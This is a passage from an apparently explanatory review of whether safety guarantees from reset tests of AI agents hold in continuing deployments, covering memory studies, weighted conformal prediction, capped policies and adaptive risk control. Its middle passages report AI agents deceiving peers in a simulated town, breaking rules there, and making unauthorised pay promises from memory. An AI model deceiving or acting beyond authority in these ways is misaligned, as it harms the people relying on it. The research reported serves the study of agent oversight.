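All 20 models scored higher with their memory than without it. Google's Gemini 4 Argon rose from 25.9 to 81.1 points out of 100, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 from 21.9 to 75.0. The gains are this large partly because Huang and colleagues deliberately set the budget for looking things up too low for an agent to rediscover everything in each task.

Huang and colleagues also changed the workplaces 26 times without telling the agents. For example, a directory might move while the rules for using it stayed the same. On the first task after a change, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra averaged 42.1 points, compared with 77.5 over all tasks, and Gemini 4 Argon averaged 50.4. The researchers then followed 487 cases in which a model's notes had been right before the change. The notes contained 21 percent of the new information after the first affected task and 65 percent after the fourth. The agents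 preserved old knowledge much better than they corrected it, keeping about 90 percent of what was still true.

When work has a deadline, memory can help mainly by speeding it up. In *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch*, Qin, Deng and colleagues (2026) had five agents build machine-learning models for series of three to five related problems, most with a 30-minute limit. All five agents found good solutions sooner when they kept their session from one problem to the next. Compared with resets, keeping the session gave an average lead of 24 points out of 100 a quarter of the way through the time limit, but 1.2 points at the deadline. Claude Sonnet 4.6 ended 7.6 points higher with its session than with resets, while the other four ended between 0.9 points lower and 0.4 points higher. Most of these comparisons rest on a single pair of runs, so differences of less than a point mean little.

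Some agents made mistakes by applying an earlier lesson too widely. In a separate test, Qin and colleagues gave agents written notes from either the same series of problems or an unrelated one. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, both kinds of notes improved the final result by similar amounts compared with no notes, so the content of the notes can't fully explain the benefit.

Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026) did the opposite in *LongDS-Bench* by adding a reset to a session that normally has none. Their benchmark consists of data analyses with about 33 requests each, in which later requests build on earlier ones. Once, partway through each analysis, they cleared GPT-5.4's variables and intermediate results but kept the conversation, so the agent could reconstruct what it had lost. The reset considerably worsened results where the uninterrupted run had done well and slightly improved them where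 it had done poorly.

Xu and colleagues reasonably see a trade-off between clearing out errors and losing useful work, but their design would produce some of the same pattern even if resets had no effect. They sorted the analyses by the score of the uninterrupted run. With or without a reset, a second run would tend to score better if the first had been unlucky and worse if it had been lucky. Running each analysis uninterrupted a second time would show how much of the pattern is due to luck.

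### Neither a lower nor an upper bound

In these experiments, keeping state between tasks changed scores by between about -20 and +55 points. A failure rate from reset episodes is therefore not automatically a lower or upper bound on the rate in service, since errors can accumulate but agents can also learn. To use it as an upper bound, a firm has to assume that the agent's history never makes its tasks harder overall. Whether that is true depends on the agent, as shown by GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek v4 Pro, which scored almost the same on Execution with resets.

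Suppose the customer-records agent fails in 1 percent of reset trials. In service, its notes usually halve the failure rate to 0.5 percent, or 5 failures in a year of 1,000 tasks. But in one year out of 20, it writes down a wrong rule early on and then fails 20 percent of the time, or 200 times. The average over many years is about 1.5 percent, which is worse than in the trials, although 19 years out of 20 are better. A firm that tested the agent on 20 simulated years would have a 36 percent chance of never seeing a bad year.

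Testing whole sequences is still sound, since a tester can treat each complete sequence as one episode and apply the rank argument to it. But this uses up data quickly, and Froger and colleagues' 255 GAIA2 tasks form only 20 sequences. Even if these were a random sample of the sequences an agent will face, 20 calibration episodes cannot support an alpha below 1/21, or about 5 percent. The guarantee would also cover only sequences of at most 20 tasks, while the firm's year has 1,000.

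### Harm instead of task scores

An agent that finds nothing and one that deletes the wrong file both get a task score of zero. *Remembering More, Risking More* (Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues, 2026) instead counts unsafe actions, such as leaking private information or making promises without authority. In one example, an agent working as an office assistant handles two emails about severance pay, one offering an employee £15,000 and the other a colleague £25,000. Its memory summarises them as a general range for European staff. When a third employee asks what to expect, the agent promises £20,000, which nobody has approved.

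An agent's violations can increase over time for reasons other than its memory. When Al-Tawaha and colleagues ran an email agent through one Enron employee's mailbox, violations increased both with and without memory because the emails became more frequent and more sensitive. To isolate the effect of memory, they froze copies of the agent's memory after different amounts of ordinary work, then tested the agent with each copy on the same fixed set of requests. They also gave these requests to an agent without memory. They attributed a violation to memory only if the agent with memory responded unsafely, the agent without it responded safely, and they could trace the unsafe content to something in memory.

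The rate of such violations rose as memory grew, both for office assistants and for agents that operate a user's computer, although no attacker had tampered with anything. The measure leaves out violations that memory prevented, so it does not give the net effect, but agents with memory also had more violations than the agent without it. The rates are a poor guide to everyday use, because many of the requests came from a set that had already caused trouble in a pilot. When Al-Tawaha and colleagues shuffled the order of the earlier work, the effect largely remained, so it depends mainly on what the memory contains. Trials with accumulated memory are still not exchangeable with reset trials, which all start with an empty memory.

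*Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) describes the longest of these experiments in calendar time, a 15-day simulation of a small town. Five copies of the town started with ten agents each and the same rules, which banned theft, violence, arson and deception. The agents could talk, trade, write laws and vote, and an agent died if it ran out of energy or if the others voted to remove it. Four of the towns each ran all their agents on a different language model, and the fifth used a mixture of the four models.

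All ten agents survived in the towns run by Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, and three survived in the mixed town. None survived in the towns run by GPT-5-mini and Grok 4.1 Fast, and the Grok agents were all dead within four days. Survival was a poor guide to conduct. The Gemini agents' thefts, assaults and arson kept increasing over the 15 days, while the GPT-5-mini agents committed few crimes but died. The Claude agents committed no crimes of these kinds, but a check against the town's accounts confirmed 18 deceptions, nearly all by agents who begged for credits while hiding the ones they had.

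Agents' behavior also seemed to depend on which other agents shared their town. Grok agents broke the rules in 4.6 percent of their actions in a town of only Grok agents, but in only 0.4 percent in the mixed town. Claude agents went from zero to 0.04 percent, but that is three violations in about 8,200 actions, too few to conclude much. If the change for Grok is real, the continuing world improved the agents' conduct, and testing the model among its own copies would have overstated how often it breaks the rules.

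Akkil and colleagues ran each town several times and say the general pattern was the same each time, but their figures come from one representative run per town. One arson attack or one vote can affect all ten agents in a town, so they are not ten independent trials. The researchers' employer, Emergence AI, builds AI agents for businesses, according to *Emergence World*, its blog page about the project, so it has a commercial interest in the subject. The researchers chose cheaper models over each developer's best, and Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have since released newer ones. The survival figures are therefore a poor basis for ranking today's models.

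The study also has no version with resets, so it cannot show how much of the difference between the towns would have appeared in short tests. The deaths were final only inside the simulation, since Akkil and colleagues could restart every town from its first day.

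## Can the guarantee be corrected for the agent's effect on its own data?

A deployed agent meets cases in different proportions from those in its tests, and its own earlier actions may cause part of the difference. If the tester knows how the proportions have changed, they can repair the rank argument by weighting each calibration case by how probable it is in deployment relative to testing, instead of counting all cases equally. This method, called weighted conformal prediction, was first developed for changes that the agent does not cause. Researchers have since extended it to changes that the agent causes repeatedly.

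### Counting some cases more than others

Suppose merges make up 10 percent of the requests in the firm's 1,000 trials but 30 percent of the requests in service. The likelihood ratio of a request is its probability in service divided by its probability in testing. A merge has a ratio of 3, and any other request has a ratio of 0.7/0.9, or about 0.78. If the tester weights each trial by its ratio, the 100 merges count as 300 trials and the other 900 trials count as 700, which matches the mix in service.

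The new case also gets a weight, and because its score is unknown, the tester treats it as infinite. The threshold is the smallest trial score for which the trials scoring at or below it carry at least 1 − α of the total weight. With equal weights, this is the ordinary rule. At an α of 1 percent, the ordinary threshold was the tenth-largest score. If the worst trials were all merges, each now counts three times, and the threshold for a new merge rises to the third-largest score.

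Tibshirani and colleagues proved in 2019 that this procedure keeps the error rate at or below α under covariate shift. Prinster, Stanton and colleagues (2024) explain in *Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution* that under this condition the inputs may change between testing and deployment, but the distribution of outcomes for a given input must stay the same. For the firm, merges may become more common, but a given merge must be as risky as it was in the trials. The proof relies on weighted exchangeability, which means that the joint density of the data is a product of one weight for each case and a factor that does not depend on the order of the cases.

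*KMM-CP* (2026), a later paper on estimating the weights, formally restates the theorem with its other condition, that any input that can occur in deployment was also possible in calibration. If the pool of past requests contained no account closures, the likelihood ratio for a closure would have a denominator of zero, and reweighting the merges and address corrections could not make up for the missing trials.

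In this setting the new mix of inputs must be fixed in advance, independently of the calibration data, which rules out most uses in which somebody learns from the data. Suppose a laboratory measures some proteins, fits a model to the results and then makes the protein that the model rates highest. The choice of that protein depends on the earlier measurements. Fannjiang and colleagues extended the weights to one round of this in 2022 and named the problem feedback covariate shift. In the next round, the choice also depends on how the first designed protein turned out. Prinster and colleagues call the repeated version multistep feedback covariate shift. The relation between a protein's sequence and its properties stays the same throughout, and only the choice of sequences changes.

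### A theorem for every distribution

Earlier papers had introduced a new kind of near-exchangeability for each new setting. Prinster and colleagues proved that none of them is necessary. Suppose a tester knows the n + 1 values in the data, including the new one, but not the order in which they occurred. The probability that value i came last is

(sum of f over all orderings that put i last) / (sum of f over all orderings),

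where f is the joint density of the whole sequence. Conformal prediction with these probabilities as weights is valid for any joint distribution that has a density. If the data are exchangeable, f is the same for every ordering, so each weight is 1/(n + 1) and the ordinary rule returns.

In the earlier session without resets, the probability of being the only task to fail was 0.045 for the merge and 0.081 each for the invoices and the phone number. If exactly one of the three tasks failed, the probability that it was the last one is 0.081/0.207, or 39 percent. In the theorem, this figure replaces the 33 percent that exchangeable tasks would give.

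We could calculate the figure of 39 percent only because we knew that a failed merge makes the invoice task fail half the time. In general the tester has to know f, and somebody who knew f could calculate the next task's failure probability without any calibration. The number of orderings is the other obstacle. Ten tasks can be ordered in 3.6 million ways, and for 1,000 tasks the number of orderings has 2,568 digits. Prinster and colleagues acknowledge both problems. They argue that a valid threshold always exists, so assumptions such as exchangeability are needed only to calculate it.

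When the agent itself causes the shift, much of f cancels. The density of a sequence is the probability that the agent chose each input, multiplied by the probability of each outcome given its input. The outcome probabilities are the same in every ordering, so they cancel in the ratio. This leaves only the agent's choice probabilities, which its software can report exactly. After more than a few steps, the sum still has too many terms to compute, so Prinster and colleagues approximate it using only the most recent choices.

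They tested this on simulated design of fluorescent proteins, starting from 32 measured sequences. Over five rounds of design, the weighted intervals for a protein's brightness contained the true value at least as often as the target required, whereas ordinary conformal prediction and the one-round correction both fell short. With a neural network as the model and weights based on the last three or four choices, the intervals met the target for ten rounds, but some were infinitely wide and therefore useless. Infinite width usually means that the agent has moved into a region about which the calibration data provide little information.

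### Changing the policy until the guarantee fits

A natural response is to limit how far the agent may move. Suppose a firm estimates the risk of fifty new policies from old data and deploys the boldest one that looks safe. It will tend to choose a policy whose risk it has underestimated by chance. *Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) builds the choice of policy into the calibration, so the guarantee covers the policy the user ends up with.

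The method starts with a safe policy, whose risk the user already accepts, and a log of what happened under it. It also takes an optimized policy, which should earn more reward but has no safety record. For each action a in a context x (everything the agent sees before it acts), the likelihood ratio is the action's probability under the optimized policy divided by its probability under the safe one. A cap β on this ratio defines a policy in between:

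π_β(a | x) ∝ min(π_new(a | x), β π_safe(a | x)),

where ∝ means that the results are rescaled to add up to 1.

Suppose the customer-records agent finds two entries that may be duplicates. The safe policy asks a human 90 percent of the time and merges them 10 percent of the time. The optimized policy asks 20 percent of the time and merges 80 percent of the time, so the ratio of optimized to safe probability for merging is 8. With a cap of 2, both actions get a value of 0.2, and after rescaling the agent merges half the time. A cap of 8 or more gives the optimized policy, and a cap of 2/9 gives the safe policy.

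The log determines the cap. Suppose it contains 1,000 such cases: 900 questions to a human, which did no damage, and 100 merges, of which four damaged a record. The user accepts damage in 3 percent of cases. With a cap of 2, the agent merges five times as often as in the log, so each logged merge has a weight of 5, and the four bad merges have a combined weight of 20 out of 1,000. The method then adds a hypothetical new case with the highest weight and the worst outcome, which raises the estimated damage rate to 25 out of 1,005, or 2.5 percent. With a cap of 3, the agent merges 60 percent of the time and the estimate is 2.98 percent. With a cap of 4, it is 3.3 percent. The search starts with the lowest cap and stops before the first one whose estimate exceeds 3 percent, so the highest whole-number cap it allows is 3.

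The deployed agent chooses actions by rejection sampling. The optimized policy proposes an action, and the software accepts it with probability β π_safe/π_new, or always if this value is above 1. With a cap of 3, the software accepts every proposal to ask and 37.5 percent of the proposals to merge, and it draws again after a rejection. Out of 100 proposals, it accepts 20 questions and 30 merges, so 60 percent of the accepted actions are merges, as intended. If the cap is small, drawing proposals from the safe policy is more efficient. Neither method requires adding up the probabilities of all possible actions, which would be impossible for a language model that can write any text.

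The theorem bounds the expected loss of the next action by

α + max(α, B − α) ε,

where B is the largest possible loss. The stability term ε measures how much the chosen cap changes, in proportion, when one case in the data takes the place of another. With an α of 3 percent, a maximum loss of 1 and an ε of 1 percent, the bound is just under 4 percent. The extra term is there because a lower cap need not mean a lower loss, which rules out the simpler proof for conformal risk control. A long log helps to keep the term small, but a handful of bad merges that decide everything, as in the example, can make it large.

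The guarantee also assumes that the safe policy's risk is at most α and that the weights are exact. In the first round, all the data come from one fixed policy, so the weights are simple ratios like those above. After several rounds, the log contains actions from several policies, each of which depended on earlier results, so exact weights again require the sum over orderings. Instead of computing that sum, Prinster and colleagues treat the past policies as one mixture.

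Guo, Prinster and colleagues (2026) point out in *High Probability Risk Control for Online Policy Learning* that no theory connects these mixture weights to the exact ones. They also object that a bound on the expected loss permits a bad result from an unlucky log. Their own method makes a table of how probable each past action is under each past policy, then finds the closest table in which every row and column adds up to 1, because each case occupied exactly one place in the sequence. They add a safety allowance that covers all candidate policies at once, so that the chosen policy's risk exceeds α with probability at most δ. This stronger guarantee holds only in the limit of many rounds. After the first round, the user can choose between a bound for finite data whose weights nobody can calculate in practice and a practical approximation whose guarantee is asymptotic.

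### Experiments with consequences that do not last

Prinster and colleagues tested the capped policies on tasks in which an agent chooses what to try next. In one task, the agent picked training examples from three public datasets, which covered robot arms, aircraft wing noise and healthcare use. A rule that the agent did not know put some examples off limits. The capped agent kept violations at the target of 20 percent while its prediction error fell, and in some cases the error ended lower than it did without the cap.

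In a harder task, a small language model with 14 million parameters proposed sequences of 32 symbols, and an artificial test function that imitates the design of biological molecules scored them. Without a cap, more than 80 percent of the proposals soon broke the rules of the test. The cap kept this rate near the limit the user set. Runs with limits above 60 percent produced the best sequences, slightly better than those from the uncapped run, probably because the agent wasted fewer attempts. A 60 percent limit would be far too high for a firm that wants to limit damaged customer records to 1 percent, so the extra performance is of little use to it.

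In another test, the task was to find the highest point of a two-dimensional function while keeping forbidden attempts to at most 40 percent. The capped search stayed well below that limit at all three levels of sampling randomness. A standard method for constrained search exceeded it at every level, and nobody could have known in advance which level, if any, would meet it.

In all these tasks the agent influences its own data only through what it learns. A forbidden sequence wastes an attempt but leaves the test function unchanged, whereas a wrong merge changes the firm's database. These experiments therefore support the correction for an agent that learns, but they provide no evidence about carry-over in the environment.

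### Paying for the shift in advance

If nobody can calculate the weights, it may still be possible to bound the shift. The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same event. If this distance is d between the distributions of scores in testing and in service, a new score exceeds the threshold with probability at most α + d. In 2023, Barber and colleagues proved a more general result for weights that the user fixes in advance, such as higher weights for recent cases. The coverage gap, which is the amount by which the error rate can exceed α, is at most a weighted average of total variation distances. Each distance compares the data with the same data after swapping one calibration case and the new case. For exchangeable data, every distance is zero.

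This bound holds for any kind of shift, including one caused by carry-over, but it quickly becomes useless if the shift accumulates. Suppose each task moves the distribution of scores by 0.001. With an α of 1 percent, the bound on the error rate is 11 percent after 100 tasks and reaches 100 percent after 990. The firm would also have to know the figure of 0.001, which depends on how its database and customers respond to the agent and which reset trials cannot reveal.

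Several groups assume such a figure and use it to change the policy gradually. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Performative Risk Control*, consider a bank whose lending rule affects how people behave, and so affects the data on which the rule is based. The bank starts with a threshold so strict that it can lose nothing. It observes a new sample of customers under the current threshold, then relaxes the threshold only as far as

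observed loss + sampling allowance + τ × (change in threshold) ≤ α.

The last term allows in advance for the customers' reaction. If τ is larger than the true rate at which losses respond to the rule, then with high probability every threshold along the way meets the limit. Li and colleagues concede that this rate is typically unknown and suggest choosing τ from knowledge of the field.

An example from control engineering shows the danger of leaving out such a term. *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which a larger safety margin causes an accident. A number x must stay at or above zero. The controller's model predicts that a positive input raises x, when it actually lowers x. The calibration runs all use a negative input, which raises x, so every run is safe. But the model's predictions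 for these runs are far off, so conformal prediction sets a large margin. To satisfy this margin when x is near zero, the new controller applies a positive input, which pushes x below zero. Adding the margin changed the policy, so the margin calculated from the old policy's runs was no longer correct.

The same group's earlier paper, by Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates*, applies a margin for policy changes to a simulated car that passes a pedestrian. A simple model predicts the pedestrian's path and the car keeps a certain radius away from it. The pedestrian shies away from the car, which the model ignores. After each batch of runs, the next radius must be at least

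q + s × (change in the car's controls),

where q is the conformal threshold from the latest runs and s is the most that the pedestrian's path can move per unit of change in the controls. The car starts with a radius known to be safe and reduces it step by step. With high confidence over the calibration runs, at least 90 percent of runs under each new plan are then safe.

With 1,000 runs per batch, the radius settled at about 0.78 and the pedestrian stayed within it at the target rate. When the researchers recalibrated after every change but omitted the margin, the share of runs in which the pedestrian stayed within the radius dropped almost to zero in the early batches, then recovered once the policy stopped changing. When they calibrated the radius once, at 0.54, and never updated it, the pedestrian went outside it in almost every run.

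In a second simulation, a quadcopter flew among five others. The radius started at 8 meters, and the first 200 runs gave a threshold of 1.31 meters. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues assumed a sensitivity of 0.6, meaning that a one-meter change in the radius could shift the threshold by up to 0.6 meters. The next radius was therefore (1.31 + 0.6 × 8)/1.6, or 3.82 meters. The radius later settled at about 1 meter. This experiment is weaker evidence that a margin is needed, because no method had any collisions. The other quadcopters had learned to avoid collisions and hardly reacted to the change. The proof that the radius converges requires a sensitivity below one third, so at 0.6 only the safety guarantee applied.

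Binny and Dixit (2025), in *Who Moved My Distribution?*, look for a fixed point instead of using a margin. A fixed point is a policy that produces data with the same distribution as the data used to calibrate it. They calibrate, deploy the new policy, collect new runs and repeat. If each round shrinks the difference between any two distributions by at least a constant factor, the process converges to a single distribution, where the conformal guarantee holds. In simulations with two or three robots, this raised the success rate by up to 9.6 percent compared with other conformal methods. The guarantee does not cover the rounds before convergence, which matters far more on a road than in a simulator.

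### New runs after every change

All these gradual methods need a new batch of independent runs whenever the policy changes. The car passes the pedestrian 1,000 times from the same starting distribution before it may change its plan, and the bank draws a new independent sample of customers under each threshold. In *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems*, Cherenson and Panagou (2026) allow the robots in a team to affect each other in any way during a mission, because each mission gets a single score. But each mission is still a new random draw, and the team runs a batch of missions under every new set of margins.

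These methods no longer assume that the environment reacts the same way to every policy, but they still assume that it resets after each run. For example, a pedestrian who had a near miss with the car in run 12 does not remember it in run 13.

The firm cannot start again in this way. If it relaxes the agent's policy in week 30, the new policy starts with a database that the old one has shaped for 29 weeks. Complaints about the old policy's merges arrive after the change, so the data reflect both policies. Theorists study this situation as performative prediction with memory. The tasks after the change also continue the same history, so they are not independent runs. A margin proportional to the latest change leaves out the damage that had already built up.

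### Weights for a whole year

The capped policy seems to suit the firm better, since it can learn from an existing log and needs no new runs. Its likelihood ratios depend only on the two policies, and the software can calculate them for every action. But the calculation above assumed that the mix of possible duplicates would stay the same as in the log. An agent that merges 60 percent of them instead of 10 percent may soon run out of easy ones, and its mistakes create confusing new entries. The ratios for the actions would still be correct, but they would not account for this change in contexts. Prinster and colleagues state that they assume a stationary environment and a stable distribution of contexts, and they suggest monitoring for changes, for instance with WATCH.

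In principle, the firm can include the changing contexts by treating a whole history as one case. The probability of a history is the product of the policy's probability for each action and the world's probability for each response. If the world responds to a given action in a given state the same way under both policies, the response probabilities cancel when we divide the history's probability under one policy by its probability under the other. This holds even if an action has permanent effects, such as a deletion. The ratio for the whole history is then the product of the likelihood ratios for all the actions.

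That product can become enormous. If the new policy is 1.1 times as likely as the old one to take each logged action, the ratio after 100 steps is 1.1¹⁰⁰, or about 13,800. A language model can reach this ratio in a single answer, because the probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the ones before it. The weights always average 1 under the old policy, so if a few histories have huge weights, many others must have weights near zero.

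The loss of information depends on how much the weights vary. Suppose the old policy chooses between two options with equal probability, and the new one chooses them with probabilities of 55 and 45 percent. The ratio at each step is then 1.1 or 0.9, and the average squared weight grows by a factor of 1.01 per step. By a common rule of thumb, the firm needs to multiply its number of histories by this average to get an equally precise estimate. The average is 2.7 after 100 steps, which is tolerable, but about 21,000 after a year of 1,000 tasks with one such choice each. Before release the firm has no logged years under the old policy, and it would need tens of thousands.

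States that never occurred in calibration are a separate problem. The cap gives some protection against actions that never occurred there. If the safe policy never deletes an entry without asking, the capped policy never will either, because its probability of doing so is at most β times zero. No similar rule applies to states. None of the 1,000 trials started from a database with seven months of the agent's own edits, and a familiar action, such as merging two entries with the same name, may be harmless in the original copy but destructive in the edited one.

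A year-long guarantee for a safe policy carries over to a new policy if the change is tiny. When the two policies are run with the same random numbers, their histories are identical until they first choose differently. If they differ with probability at most 1 in 100,000 per task, the union bound puts the probability of any difference in a year of 1,000 tasks at no more than 1 percent. The risk of a disaster during the year is therefore at most one percentage point higher under the new policy than under the safe one. This argument requires no resets or stable contexts, only that the world responds to both policies in the same way. The firm can check how much the policies differ from their action probabilities, at least in the states it has seen. It would still need to know the safe policy's risk over a full year in service, which its reset trials do not measure.

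## Do guarantees that hold for every data sequence cover a continuing world?

Every correction in the previous section depended on knowing how the data would change, either through exact likelihood ratios or through an assumed limit on the shift. Other methods assume nothing about how the data arise, but their guarantee is weaker because it bounds the share of errors over a whole sequence of tasks, not the probability of an error on the next one. Prinster and colleagues describe these methods and reweighting as the two main approaches for agents that influence their own data.

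### A threshold that corrects itself

*Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift* (Gibbs and Candès, 2021) introduced the first such method. Split conformal prediction sets a threshold once, before the new cases arrive, whereas adaptive conformal inference moves it after every case. The original version does this indirectly, by adjusting the error rate that goes into conformal prediction. Later papers adjust the threshold directly, which is easier to follow.

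Suppose every score lies between 0 and a known maximum B. The method announces a threshold q_t before step t, and then the score arrives. Let e_t be 1 if the score exceeds the threshold, which counts as an error, and 0 otherwise. The next threshold is

q_{t+1} = q_t + η(e_t − α),

where η is a step size that the user chooses. With an α of 1 percent, one error raises the threshold by as much as 99 successes lower it, so the threshold stays level when 1 percent of steps are errors.

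The proof of the guarantee is short. If we add up the updates over T steps, all the thresholds in between cancel, which leaves

q_{T+1} − q_1 = η × (number of errors − αT).

The left side cannot become large. Once the threshold is above B, no score can exceed it, so it falls. Once it is below 0, every score exceeds it, so it rises. If the first threshold is between 0 and B, the first and last thresholds therefore differ by at most B + η. Dividing by η gives

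|number of errors − αT| ≤ (B + η)/η.

For the customer-records agent, let the score be the share of affected records that a task damages, so B is 1. Before each task the software outputs a limit on this share, and an error is a task whose damage exceeds that limit. With a step size of 0.05, an α of 1 percent and 10,000 tasks, αT is 100 and the right side is 21, so the software makes at most 121 errors.

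The proof doesn't use probability, so the scores can drift, depend on each other or respond to the agent. A wrong merge in task 40 may cause the error in task 900, and customers may change their requests because of what the agent did to their records, but the count still cannot exceed 121. This bound would hold even against an opponent who saw every past threshold and picked the worst next task. The argument therefore applies to a continuing world, and it doesn't require resets, independence or likelihood ratios.

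Gibbs and Candès tested the method on stock prices, which also have only one history. They predicted daily volatility using intervals meant to contain the true value 90 percent of the time. The non-adaptive version missed this target for long periods on some stocks, including Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis. The adaptive version's success rate over two-year windows varied no more than it would if each interval independently had a 90 percent chance of being correct. The four stocks they displayed were ones on which the non-adaptive version clearly failed, but the adaptive version did well on all 12 they examined.

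The guarantee limits how often the firm's forecasts are wrong, but not how much damage the agent does. If the agent destroyed half of the affected records in every task, the threshold would settle near 0.5 and the forecasts would still be right about 99 percent of the time.

The fixed allowance of 21 errors also matters more in a short run. In the firm's year of 1,000 tasks, the bound is 31 errors, or 3.1 percent. The firm can lower the bound to 10 errors by starting with a threshold of 1, but each success then lowers the threshold by only 0.0005. The threshold would take all 1,000 tasks to fall to 0.5, so for the whole year the software would warn that any task might ruin at least half the records it touches.

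### Errors that nobody reports

The method requires feedback after each task on whether the score exceeded the threshold, but in deployment nobody has the correct database to compare with. If an error goes unnoticed, the software records a success and lowers the threshold. The bound then applies only to recorded errors, so a firm that notices half of its errors could have 242 in 10,000 tasks.

*Online Conformal Prediction with Adversarial Semi-Bandit Feedback via Regret Minimization* (Yang, Kim and Park, 2026) relaxes this requirement somewhat. Its method is given the true outcome only when that outcome lies inside the predicted set, and it still controls the long-run error rate against an opponent who reacts to earlier decisions. However, the feedback always shows whether the method made an error, and the firm may not have that information.

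Feedback can also arrive late. If complaints take 200 tasks to reach the firm, the software can make 200 errors before its threshold first changes. *Capacity-Constrained Delayed Feedback for Online Conformal Risk Control* (2026) considers delays combined with a limit on how many open cases a system can track, so that some feedback never arrives. The method has to choose which cases to follow, how long to follow them, and how cautious to be.

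This approach assumes reliable feedback instead of a reset. The firm can check at least part of that assumption by having people examine a random sample of finished tasks.

### From forecasts to decisions

A firm would usually prefer to limit the damage itself. Lekeufack, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal Decision Theory*, apply the same kind of update to an agent's actions. A setting λ controls how boldly the agent acts, and after each step the agent observes a loss ℓ_t between 0 and 1. The next setting is

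λ_{t+1} = λ_t + η(α − ℓ_t),

so a large loss makes the agent more cautious and a small one makes it slightly bolder. For the customer-records agent, λ could run from 0, where it hands every request to a human, to 1, where it never asks.

Forecasts have a setting that cannot fail, since a limit of "everything may be lost" is always correct. Actions need not have one, so Lekeufack and colleagues have to assume it. They call a family of decision rules eventually safe if there are a setting λ_safe and a number of steps K with the following property: whenever the agent stays at λ_safe or below for K steps, its average loss over those steps is at most α. This must hold for every possible sequence of situations. The average loss after t steps is then at most

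α + [(λ₁ − λ_safe)/η + K] / t,

provided t is at least K. The proof adds up the updates as before and uses the assumption to show that λ cannot fall forever.

Earlier methods required K to be 1, so the cautious setting had to work immediately. A larger K covers, for example, a robot that needs several steps to change course. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) applies the theory to the oversight of AI agents and explains the idea behind the assumption, which is that enough caution should eliminate harmful actions entirely after a limited time.

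This bound can be much weaker when recovery from a mistake is slow. Suppose the firm's agent starts at a λ of 0.5, the safe setting is 0 and the step size is 0.05. If asking a human immediately prevents all damage, K is 1 and the average loss over 1,000 tasks is at most 2.1 percent. Now suppose that after a serious mistake, the next five tasks have a loss of 1 even if the agent asks about everything. The average over K tasks then falls to 1 percent only if K is at least 500, which raises the bound for the year to 52 percent. The actual loss would probably be much lower, but the theorem no longer rules out very high losses for the year.

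In one of their simulations, a robot crossed a busy area using recorded movements of real pedestrians. The controller's target was an average distance of at least two meters to the nearest person. With a large enough step size, the robot never hit anyone. When the step size was too small, the controller reacted too slowly and the robot collided with people. An average distance of two meters does not rule out a collision, because the robot can offset close approaches by staying far from people at other times.

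### Why a trap breaks the assumption

Suppose the agent overwrites the customer database and its only backup in task 200. The loss is the share of a task's required records that are missing or wrong, so every later task has a loss of 1. The controller lowers λ until the agent hands everything to humans, who can't find the records either. The average loss for the year is at least 80 percent.

This does not contradict the theorem, because the agent was not eventually safe. In a trap, the average loss over any K steps is high under every setting, so no λ_safe exists. Recovery in five tasks required a K of 500, and no finite K is enough when the loss is permanent.

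The firm could satisfy the assumption by counting only new damage. The overwriting in task 200 then has a loss of 1, and later tasks have a loss of 0 because nothing is left to destroy. The bound holds, but the disaster adds only 0.1 percentage points to the year's average. The controller would also make the agent a little bolder after each later task, because the recorded losses are below α. So a permanent loss either makes the theorem inapplicable or counts as a single bad step.

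Lekeufack and colleagues acknowledge that a safe decision may not exist and that finding one requires knowledge of the particular field. *Safe Decentralized Multi-Agent Control using Black-Box Predictors* (2024), which uses their theory to steer robots around each other, has to assume that cautious enough decisions exist. The firm can test its most cautious setting in reset trials, but only from starting states that its engineers think of. Even handing a request to a human may be unsafe, for example if the agent stops halfway through a merge and leaves both entries unusable.

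### What a long-run average leaves out

A guarantee for the next step that also holds for arbitrary data would be stronger but nearly useless, as Srinivas (2025) explains in *Online Conformal Prediction with Efficiency Guarantees*. Suppose an outcome can be any number between 0 and 1, and the predicted set must contain it with probability at least 99 percent, whatever its value. Each number must then be in the set with at least that probability, so the set must cover at least 99 percent of the range on average. A method that ignores the data and picks such a set at random does equally well. *Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) similarly concludes that when shifts are large and unknown, methods based on measuring the departure from exchangeability no longer help, and only the weaker guarantee on average remains.

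Useless predictions can satisfy that weaker guarantee too. Liang, Ren and Chen (2026) point out in *Optimal training-conditional regret for online conformal prediction* that a method can reach exactly the right long-run error rate by always predicting either every possible outcome or none. With an α of 1 percent, it could predict every outcome 99 times and then predict none once, which is certain to be wrong. Its average error rate would be exactly 1 percent, but its error rate at each step would be either 0 or 100 percent.

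Adaptive conformal inference can drift towards this behavior even on easy data. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024) proved in *Online conformal prediction with decaying step sizes* that, with a constant step size and independent draws from one distribution, the threshold will infinitely often be so low that every prediction fails, and infinitely often so high that none can. Such extremes may be very rare. With the firm's settings, for example, it would take about 20 errors in close succession to raise the threshold from 0 to 1. But smaller swings are common, because a constant step size keeps moving the threshold no matter how much data has accumulated.

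They propose steps that shrink over time, so that the threshold settles if the data are stable. The bound for arbitrary data is then looser, with an allowance of (B + η₁)/η_T errors, where η₁ is the first step size and η_T the last. With steps of 1/t^0.6, a schedule they used in their experiments, the firm could have up to 602 errors in 10,000 tasks instead of 121.

In tests on electricity demand in New South Wales and on a shuffled set of images, constant and shrinking step sizes both quickly reached the target success rate of 90 percent over the whole run. The constant step size looked better over windows of 1,000 steps because its success rate stayed closer to the target, but it did this by overcorrecting. After several errors in a row, it made the next sets so wide that they were almost certain to contain the correct answer. Its error rate at individual steps was much less stable than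 with shrinking steps.

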